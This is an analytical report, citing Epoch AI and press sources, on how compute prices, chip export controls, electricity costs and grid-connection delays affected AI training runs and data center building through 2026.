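Meta, which also owns a very large stock of chips, discussed leasing about $10 billion of capacity to Anthropic in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). Matsuoka goes too far in counting Meta and xAI as "former AI labs" because of such deals, since both were still investing heavily in their own models. The leases do suggest that high rents can move compute from developers whose models earn less to those whose models earn more. This shift need not reduce the total amount of training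 across the industry.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a leading developer making a smaller final training run than before. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later, well before the price rise. Research compute spending rose over the same period, as described earlier, so the question is why OpenAI put less of that spending into the final run.

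Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to be useful, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then made post-training much more productive, so that tripling its compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

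Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling the post-training costs another $4 million and improves the model by at least as much. Each extra dollar buys about 100 times more improvement in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold, to $20 million, and still match the older model. The saving varies by test, and the estimate rests on limited data.

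According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply its new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because this would have needed many experiments and specially prepared data, and experiments on a bigger model take longer and use more chips. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had been expecting a model named GPT-5 since late 2023.

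OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger run. GPT-4.5 was already too large to train on any single cluster OpenAI had, so the company trained it across several, according to an interview with its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in the technical notes *GPT 4.5*. Transformer reported that a run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step in OpenAI's usual pattern, would have used about half of the company's chips for months.

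GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as its larger training run predicted, or more, although some commentators took its lukewarm reception as evidence that larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow based the prediction on Meta's eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, so the training methods had little time to improve and the differences between the models come mostly from their size. tmychow used the relationship between compute and test scores in those models to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, however, other ways of improving a model had become much cheaper.

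OpenAI's choice was therefore mostly a better use of the same money, not a response to a higher price of compute. Cost still mattered, because a developer with unlimited chips would not have had to choose. Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, so it would soon cost as much as pre-training, and tripling it would become expensive. The forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 is hard to check, because developers have published little about the size of their newer models.

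The cost of running GPT-4.5 had a more visible effect. OpenAI charged outside developers $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $150 per million it produced, which the notes put at 15 and 10 times the price of the earlier GPT-4o. Sam Altman said at the launch that OpenAI had run out of GPUs and would have to release the model in stages. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its service for outside developers, and it did so in July, less than five months after the launch. It pointed developers to GPT-4.1, which performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

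Running costs can matter more than training costs because a developer pays for the final training run once but pays for inference with every answer. If each GPT-5 answer had cost five times as much, OpenAI's $4 billion inference bill for the model's four months in the lead would have been $20 billion, more than three times its revenue. This gives developers a reason to keep the models they sell small, but they may still train very large models and use their output to teach smaller ones, a technique called distillation. For that reason, Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs influenced GPT-5.

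### Companies that stopped training frontier models

Several well-funded start-ups left the frontier in 2024 and early 2025, as the total cost of a competitive model grew much faster than they could raise money. The unit price of compute had little to do with their departures, since it had not yet spiked. The cost of training runs grew 2.4 times a year. If the price of a frontier cluster grew at the same rate from GPT-4's $800 million, it would have reached about $4.6 billion two years later.

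The most direct evidence comes from Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. In August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, which also paid to license the company's technology. Character.AI said it would rely more on models from other developers. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", even for a start-up with a very large budget. The founders' departure must also have made it harder to continue training them.

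Adept, which was building AI agents to operate office software, had raised a little over $400 million. When Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team in June 2024, Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for its models. Cost was the main reason Adept gave, although Amazon's offer also made leaving attractive.

Inflection is a less clear case. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in early March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 percent of the training compute. Later that month Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, with most of the staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI systems to businesses. It could evidently still afford to train near the frontier, but it lacked a product that earned enough to pay for the next few models. Weak expected returns therefore probably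 contributed more to the change than the current cost of training.

In 2024, the German developer Aleph Alpha moved from competing on models to software that helps companies and governments use AI, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped pursuing the largest models in early 2025 and moved much of its training team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee argued that only the technology giants could afford such models, but Chinese companies also had trouble getting chips at any price.

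All five companies could stop developing frontier models and stay in the AI business, because building on another developer's model was getting cheaper. Matsuoka estimates that reproducing the previous generation's abilities from an open-weight model now costs about one-fortieth as much as a frontier run, and expects the gap to exceed a thousandfold by 2030. A company that needs only an adequate model has little reason to pay for its own large run.

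These departures reduced the number of developers at the frontier, as the contest model predicts when entry becomes more expensive, but they did not visibly slow the growth of the largest training runs. Many of the researchers moved to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could give them more compute.

### Universities

Universities dropped out earlier and more completely. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Compute costs are an obvious cause. At $2 per chip-hour, about $2 million would buy a university 10^24 FLOP of training compute, one five-hundredth of the amount used to train Grok 4.

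The same researchers also found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Higher pay attracted some and better access to compute attracted others, so the two causes are hard to separate. Even with more money for chips, universities would have had to compete with companies for people who know how to use them. Falling compute prices have not reversed the trend, because frontier training runs have grown faster than prices have fallen.

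## What happened in China when chips became scarce?

China's chip shortage is a cleaner test than the 2026 price rise because Chinese developers' own demand did not cause it. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, which raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers but not for their American rivals. Chinese labs kept training, but on much smaller runs, and their best models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average.

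### How the controls raised the price of compute

The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips with certain characteristics in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. Commerce began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, so its own policy has caused part of the shortage since then.

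Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts those H20s as equal to about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100 equivalent. In two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the manufacturer's price of an actual H100 was about $25,000. Legal buyers in China were therefore paying about three times as much for the same amount of arithmetic. The premium was smaller for inference, which depends more on memory, because the H20 has fast memory.

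Smuggled chips were a cheaper option, though still expensive. Reselling a controlled chip is legal inside China, and brokers there charged about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's compute. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect.

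Chinese companies could also buy Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

| Way of getting compute | Rough cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| H100 at the manufacturer's price | $25,000 |
| Smuggled H100 in three brokers' deals | $48,000 to $52,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, including the buildings | $79,000 |
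| H20, until April 2025 | $82,000 |

A company could avoid most of this price increase by renting chips in a foreign data center, which US rules generally permit if the customer and the intended use pass screening. Companies that did so probably paid near the world price, so a two- to threefold increase is closer to the most that Chinese developers faced than to the average.

### The gap in compute and the gap in capability

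About 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Huawei cannot close this gap soon. It will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much AI compute.

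Chinese training runs have stayed small as a result. Epoch AI estimated the training compute for most of the models in the next table, and Cunningham (2026) estimated it for the last two in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative, and the one for Kimi K3 assumes that its developer, Moonshot, used as much training text as Meituan did for LongCat.

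| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 (March 2025 version) |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |
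| LongCat 2.0 | China | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10^25 | not scored |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 | not scored |

Kimi K3's training run was only slightly larger than GPT-4's, though it came more than three years later. Chinese labs were much closer in capability, with their best models trailing the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, or seven on average. Epoch AI's data on this lag begins after the first export controls, so it cannot show whether the controls widened it.

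Estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

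Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7 percent gap between the top American and Chinese models. Such figures can greatly understate the difference because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests that CAISI used. On an unpublished test of translating software into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

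### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou owned by a hedge fund, became the best-known example of training with little compute. It reported that the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip made for the Chinese market. It priced each chip-hour at $2, for a total of about $5.6 million.

The figure is believable. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of the run's total computation by the chip-hours shows that the H800s worked at about 22 percent of their peak speed, which is normal. The run cost little because it used about a sixth as much computation as GPT-4's.

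Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. The training compute of a language model is roughly:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, but activates only 37 billion at a time. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every parameter had been active, the run would have needed 18 times as much compute and cost about $100 million.

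DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, compressed the data the model keeps in memory as it processes text, and wrote its own code to schedule traffic between chips. It wrote the scheduling code because Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to comply with the export controls. Mixture-of-experts models are older than the export controls, and American developers use them too.

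DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded staff and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $50 million at the price of H100s. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the research behind it cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is still about 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

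A lab with plenty of chips can make these savings too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a small open-weight model trained with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which scored 140 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139 with 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP seven months earlier. OpenAI could train about as efficiently as DeepSeek when it chose to make a small model, and it could use the same methods on many more chips.

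### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's chips come much closer to matching Nvidia's for inference (answering users) than for training. Cunningham estimated that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips, but the frontier training work of eight to ten. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates during training, so slow connections and failures reduce performance more than they do in inference.

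Large training runs on Chinese chips are still possible. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model performs below the leading models and activates only about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Cunningham found Meituan's account technically plausible and estimated that the run took about 33 days. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips, compared with about five days on the same number of GB300s.

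Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable, poorly documented software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading labs still relied on Nvidia while they explored domestic chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's hardware, and Reuters reported that it used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but DeepSeek has not shown that it used them for the expensive first stage.

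### Learning from American models

Chinese labs also saved compute through distillation, training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for penalties on the practice and did not show how much weaker the Chinese models would be without it.

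Distillation lets a lab skip some of the costly experiments that show what works. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should therefore spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so little can be concluded from these companies' accounts.

Distillation also makes the natural experiment harder to interpret. The seven-month lag measures how quickly Chinese labs can follow a frontier that American companies pay to advance. If export controls had applied to every developer, nobody would have had a stronger model to distill, and progress would probably have slowed by more than seven months.

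### Did the labs lack chips or money?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by coverage of his remarks, which suggests that at least some of the remarks were genuine.

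Liang also said that the largest American models activate about 800 billion parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens of text, the amount used for LongCat, would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the final run would cost only about $370 million. Liang's claim makes sense if it includes the research around the run, which might bring the total to $3.7 billion, and if compute costs three times as much in China, which would raise the total to $11 billion. DeepSeek's compute at the time equaled about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, which would need more than a year for the final run alone.

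Chinese labs also have much less to spend. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about half of what it spent on research compute in the year to June 2025. An interviewee in The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) said Chinese start-ups found it harder than American ones to raise money at home.

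Some of the Chinese labs' limits had nothing to do with chips. In the unofficial recording behind Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek could not pay for as much high-quality data labeling as American labs, and that labeling costs the same in both countries. He later said that time was the real bottleneck for labeling. Engineers are cheaper in China, at about $57,000 a year according to Fortune (2026), so some of the labs' apparent efficiency comes from lower pay.

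Higher prices explain only part of the gap in compute. With a fixed budget, a lab that pays two to three times as much for compute gets between a half and a third as much of it. DeepSeek had a twentieth of its rivals' compute, so most of the difference must come from a smaller budget, perhaps a seventh to a tenth the size of theirs. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, while OpenAI spent $5 billion, 35 times as much. If MiniMax also paid higher prices, the gap in compute was wider still.

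This calculation understates the effect of the controls in one respect, because it assumes a lab can buy as many chips as it likes at the higher price. A lab that wants 100,000 of the best chips in one place may not find them in China at any price. The controls probably also reduced budgets, since investors had less reason to fund a company that could not buy the chips it needed.

Money became much easier to raise in 2026. Besides DeepSeek's $7.4 billion, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion, and Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July. But more money does not guarantee more chips. According to the minutes, production capacity was the main constraint on Huawei's newest system.

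Relaxing the controls would increase supply, but rich companies would benefit most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost $75 billion, ten times what DeepSeek raised. Large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could buy many of them, but most start-ups would be limited by money long before supply became a constraint.

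## Do electricity prices affect how much AI is trained?

Electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of compute than chips, which are the largest part and for which Chinese labs paid up to three times the world price. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 7 percent to the yearly cost of a large American AI data center. When gas prices in Europe and Asia jumped after war broke out with Iran in 2026, one leading developer gave energy costs as a reason for pausing a project. But getting enough power on time is a bigger problem for developers than its price, and many pay well above the grid price to get it sooner.

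### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI modeled the yearly cost of a typical data center that an American hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) owns and fills with Nvidia's GB200 servers. The computing equipment can draw one gigawatt. Cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum on average. Epoch AI averaged industrial electricity prices across the states, giving more weight to those with more data center projects, and got 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly bill is:

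1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, so electricity accounts for 7 percent. Servers, networking and buildings account for most of the rest. Epoch AI converted their purchase prices into yearly costs that cover both wear and the return investors require. On this basis, $1 billion of servers costs about $240 million a year, and $1 billion of buildings, which last longer, costs about $130 million.

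Electricity's share of the yearly cost depends on how long the servers stay in use. If they are replaced after three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5 percent. If they last seven years, the cost is about $7 billion and the share is 8 percent. Cottier and colleagues' figure for training runs is a little higher, at 9 percent, partly because it excludes the cost of the building.

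The electricity for a single training run is cheap too. Training Grok 4 took about 0.31 terawatt-hours, or 0.2 percent of the electricity AI used in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $26 million, roughly 5 percent of the run's probable amortized cost.

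The next table shows how a lasting rise in electricity prices would change the cost of Epoch AI's data center. The last two columns show the effect on compute for a developer that weighs returns against price (b = 0.5) and for one with a fixed budget.

| Price of electricity | Yearly cost of the site | Compute, developer weighing returns | Compute, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents per kWh | $8.5 billion | – | – |
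| Twice as high | $9.1 billion | Down 13% | Down 7% |
| Three times as high | $9.7 billion | Down 23% | Down 12% |
| Five times as high | $10.9 billion | Down 39% | Down 22% |

The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a 13 percent cut would delay a run of any given size by about a month. If b is 0.8, doubling the price of electricity cuts compute by 29 percent.

Electricity prices already differ between countries by as much as the rises in the table. 许 (2026), in *欧洲AI雄心难过“能源关*, cites a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which found that companies in the European Union paid two to three times the American price for electricity. If everything else cost the same, Epoch AI's data center would cost 7 to 14 percent more a year in Europe than in the United States.

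### The gas shock of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) found in April that gas prices had risen about 70 percent in Europe and Asia but had stayed stable in the United States. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price.

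Like the American export controls, the shock did not come from developers' own demand, and it hit some regions much harder than others.

The shock also lasted. The United States and Iran reached an interim peace agreement in June, but LNG shipments through the strait remained well below normal, according to the International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). The conflict then flared up again. The main European gas price rose from about €32 per megawatt-hour in February (The Brussels Times, *European gas price benchmark at highest level since 2022*, 2026) to near €100 on 3 November (EconoTimes, *Dutch TTF Gas Contract Traded Near EUR 100 Early on Nov. 3*, 2026).

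Gas often sets the price of electricity even where it supplies a minority of it, because the market price has to cover the costs of the most expensive plant needed. A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns two megawatt-hours of gas for each one it sells, so its fuel cost per megawatt-hour of electricity would have risen from about €64 in February to €200 in November. If gas plants set the price in every hour, a one-gigawatt data center would pay nearly €1 billion more a year, roughly a tenth of its total cost. The true increase would be smaller, because gas does not always set the price and some operators buy power on long contracts.

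### Running sites, planned sites and chip factories

In its April analysis, Epoch AI expected data centers already running to stay open. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and rents for more than $15,000 a year. Once the owner has paid for the chip, switching it off would save money only if the price of power rose roughly fifteenfold. A much smaller rise would make it worthwhile for a Bitcoin miner to switch off, because electricity is most of the miner's cost.

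Planned data centers were more exposed, because their owners could still decide not to build. Cloud companies earn lower margins than Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC, and some neoclouds have weak finances. Epoch AI thought a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could stop some projects. In the United States, the price of electricity would have to rise about 2.4-fold to add 10 percent to total costs. In Europe, where power already costs two to three times as much, a 70 percent rise would add 9 to 13 percent.

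Epoch AI also explained why such cancellations might not change the world total much. Nvidia could cut its prices if customers could no longer afford to power its chips, and rising rents could make a marginal site profitable again. Builders also consider energy costs over many years, and Europe and Asia could find other supplies in that time. American sites could eventually take over some of the work, although they too need land and grid connections.

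Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend heavily on imported gas, and a stoppage at those factories would affect AI developers everywhere. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's total, but its bill was about $3 billion, under 3 percent of its revenue. If that cost doubled, TSMC could absorb the increase or pass it on to Nvidia, which keeps about three-quarters of a chip's price after paying its suppliers. Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. Governments could also ration power, but Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to protect their chip factories first.

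The shortage of helium looked more serious at first. Chipmakers use the gas to cool silicon wafers, and the Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium. After Iranian strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, production could not restart immediately even if the strait reopened, according to a note by the credit rating agency Moody's cited in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*. However, chipmakers can outbid most other buyers, and South Korea had enough reserves to last until June. Epoch AI's explanation of why chip rents rose in 2026 does not include energy or helium.

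### What happened to data center plans

OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK on 9 April 2026 is the clearest case of a leading developer naming the cost of energy as a reason not to build. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that the project was planned to start with 8,000 chips in north-east England and grow to as many as 31,000. The article identified copyright law as the main regulatory complaint.

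Energy costs were probably not the only reason for the pause. Bloomberg linked it to OpenAI's efforts to rein in its spending before selling shares to the public, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties were behind it. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, before the war.

These sums were small for OpenAI. Electricity for 31,000 chips would cost about $31 million a year at American prices, or $1,000 per chip, and tripling the price would add $62 million. Newer chips draw more power than an H100, but even three times that increase would be well under 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The price of power could easily affect where OpenAI put those chips, but hardly how many it bought worldwide.

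Britain lost a second large customer in October, when Microsoft withdrew from a £2 billion data center that the neocloud Nscale planned at Loughton, in Essex. Nscale had aimed to open it in 2027 but learned that the site would not get enough power until the 2030s, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment on its reasons, but the missing grid connection is a possible explanation that fits the dates. Nscale said it remained committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

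Developers kept planning data centres in Europe even with gas at three times its February price. In December 2026, Schmidt and Joyner counted thousands of projects across the continent (*Europe's data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains*). Plans are weak evidence of construction, though, because developers often file several requests for a single project and seldom announce the ones they drop.

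About a month after the war began, Microsoft promised $5.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure in Singapore and another $1 billion in Thailand, according to Ang (2026) in *Asia’s AI playbook gets a reality check*. South Korea's chip exports reached a record $32.8 billion in March, more than 150 percent above a year earlier. These figures date from early in the shock, before gas prices peaked.

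The Gulf had a different problem. Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle data centers and threatened Stargate UAE, a site of more than a gigawatt under construction for OpenAI. Ang quotes a property executive who said AI companies had started looking at Southeast Asia and India after investing heavily in the Middle East. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers.

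The boom continued in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, published in September 2026, estimates that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That growth came mostly from projects that companies had begun before the war, so it shows only that the shock did not interrupt them.

### Why public laboratories cut back in 2022

Europe had a worse gas shock in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Gas prices briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, according to The Brussels Times' *European gas price peaks at just over €80* (2026). Some publicly funded laboratories used less computing power and electricity. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended that year's accelerator run two weeks early and planned to operate about 20 percent less in 2023. The operators of ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, lowered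 the default speed of its processors, which saved power but slowed many programs.

These laboratories resembled the developer with a fixed budget, but the price of power affected a much larger share of their spending. Suppose a supercomputing center gets €10 million a year to run a machine it already owns, and spends half of it on electricity. If the price doubles and its funder pays no more, that €5 million buys half as much power. The center can lay off staff or run the machine less, which it can do immediately.

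Like a physics experiment, an AI company that owns its chips has already paid for its equipment, but it earns far more from each hour the chips run than it spends on power. A physics experiment can also wait until spring without losing customers, while an AI developer that waits may fall behind a rival.

Cost was only one reason for the cuts in 2022. Governments feared power shortages that winter, and CERN wanted to relieve the French grid as well as save money. AI developers were less exposed to Europe's energy crisis because they trained most of the largest models in the United States. Profitable European companies are a closer comparison, and Epoch AI knew of no broad shutdown among the continent's most profitable factories that year.

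### Waiting for a grid connection

A developer can be unable to get electricity even when its price is low. Before a grid operator connects a large data center or power plant, it studies how the new site would change power flows and whether the network needs new equipment. The median wait to connect an American power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to the magazine Works in Progress. 许 cites the IEA for waits of 7 to 10 years at the main European data center hubs, Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin. Ang reports waits of up to 10 years in Japan.

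Some governments now ration access to power directly. Ireland has begun requiring new data centers to supply some of their own power, and Denmark's emergency plan for its grid gives large data centers the lowest priority, according to 许.

Most American sites still use the grid, but Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected its spare capacity to run out by 2027 (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026). The firm estimates that new power plants add only about 15 gigawatts a year that operators can rely on at peak demand. It forecasts that data centers alone will add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. Solar farms and batteries add much more capacity on paper, but grid planners count only a fraction of it because the sun sets and batteries run down.

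Delays in getting power can matter far more than its price. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a developer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029. The compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, so a developer that relied on that site alone would fall behind by a factor of 25. Leading developers avoid this by spreading their work over many sites.

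Estimates of how many data center projects are late differ widely. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* estimates that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data center capacity planned for 2026 is at risk of delay or cancellation, mainly because of shortages of transformers and other electrical equipment. SemiAnalysis considers such claims overblown. It forecasts 21 gigawatts for the year, well above the NYU paper's total, so the two probably count different projects.

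### What developers pay to get power sooner

Developers increasingly build their own gas-fired power plants next to their data centers. xAI popularized this in 2024, when it rented truck-mounted turbines and engines to power its first Colossus cluster while it waited for grid power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by September 2026 manufacturers had firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI, including 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter. Only about 3 gigawatts of American data center capacity was expected to be running on such power by the end of the year.

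On-site power usually costs more than grid power. A plant for a one-gigawatt site costs about $5 billion. Spreading that cost at the yearly rate Epoch AI assumes for buildings gives about $650 million a year before fuel and maintenance, which is more than the entire grid bill the plant replaces. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, attribute most of the premium to spare equipment, since a single plant has to match the reliability of a whole grid. One Texas site has 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, though much of that margin covers cooling.

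Some developers reduce the premium by accepting more interruptions. Many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators, and Meta aims to keep them running 99 percent of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year.

Paying more for on-site power makes sense because delay costs so much. Pandey and colleagues put the revenue from renting out AI computing at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At $11 billion, Epoch AI's data center would earn $2.5 billion a year after all its costs. Its owner would do better to open now than to wait if on-site power cost less than about five times the grid price, or 44 cents per kilowatt-hour. This assumes that the owner has no other site for its chips.

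Holbrook and colleagues give a much higher figure for a company that sells answers from its own models. They estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the power plant in about 20 days. That is a best case, and SemiAnalysis sells its energy data to clients in the industry. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and forecasts of its capacity at the end of 2026 range from 3 to 6 gigawatts. This implies roughly $11 billion to $23 billion a year per gigawatt, including the capacity it uses for research. Even at that rate, three to five months of revenue would pay for the plant.

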